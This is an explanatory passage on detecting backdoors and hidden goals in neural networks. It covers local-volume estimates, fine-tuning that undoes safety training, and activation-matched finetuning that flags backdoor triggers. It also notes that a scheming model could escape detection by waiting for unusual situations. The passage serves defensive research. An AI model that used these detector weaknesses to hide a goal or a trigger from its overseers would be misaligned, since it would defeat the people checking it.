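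*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) examined Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on insecure code. The model kept its abilities over a wide range along the direction in which that fine-tuning moved the weights, but stayed safe only over a narrow range. A model can therefore become unsafe while remaining capable. Because the result covers only one direction from one model, it shows how easily a particular change can undo safety training, but not how much volume unsafe models occupy in parameter space.

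### Volume as a detector of hidden behavior

Scherlis and Belrose hoped that local volume could eventually help detect backdoors and scheming, and they had a promising result with their poisoned image classifier. It behaved just like the normal network on the clean training pictures, but its local volume was smaller, even when they measured it using only those pictures. Local volume can therefore reveal a difference between two networks that doesn't show up in their answers to the same pictures.

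A hidden goal might be much harder to detect this way. A network that memorizes arbitrary labels for 10,000 pictures in ten classes has to store up to 33,000 bits, which corresponds to 10,000 orders of magnitude in volume. A hidden goal that takes 50 bits corresponds to only 15. That would still make the network about 10¹⁵ times less likely to be drawn at random. But Scherlis and Belrose's individual samples vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, so their estimates could easily miss a difference of 15.

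Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because local volume also falls as a network learns more, so EleutherAI's decision not to pursue the method is unsurprising. Related ideas remain in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a paper on detecting when a network reaches its output through an unusual internal process, discusses the local learning coefficient as a measure of effective complexity.

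Methods that examine a network's internal activity have had clearer success with planted backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model's activations with those of a model fine-tuned to match them, and searches for groups of prompts on which the two still differ. It tested eight backdoored language models, four of them from other researchers. In all eight, the prompts containing the trigger stood out by between 7 and 205 standard deviations, against a cutoff of 1.645. However, the method only ranks groups of prompts that someone has already collected, 518 of them in one example, so it could miss a schemer waiting for a situation unlike any in those prompts.
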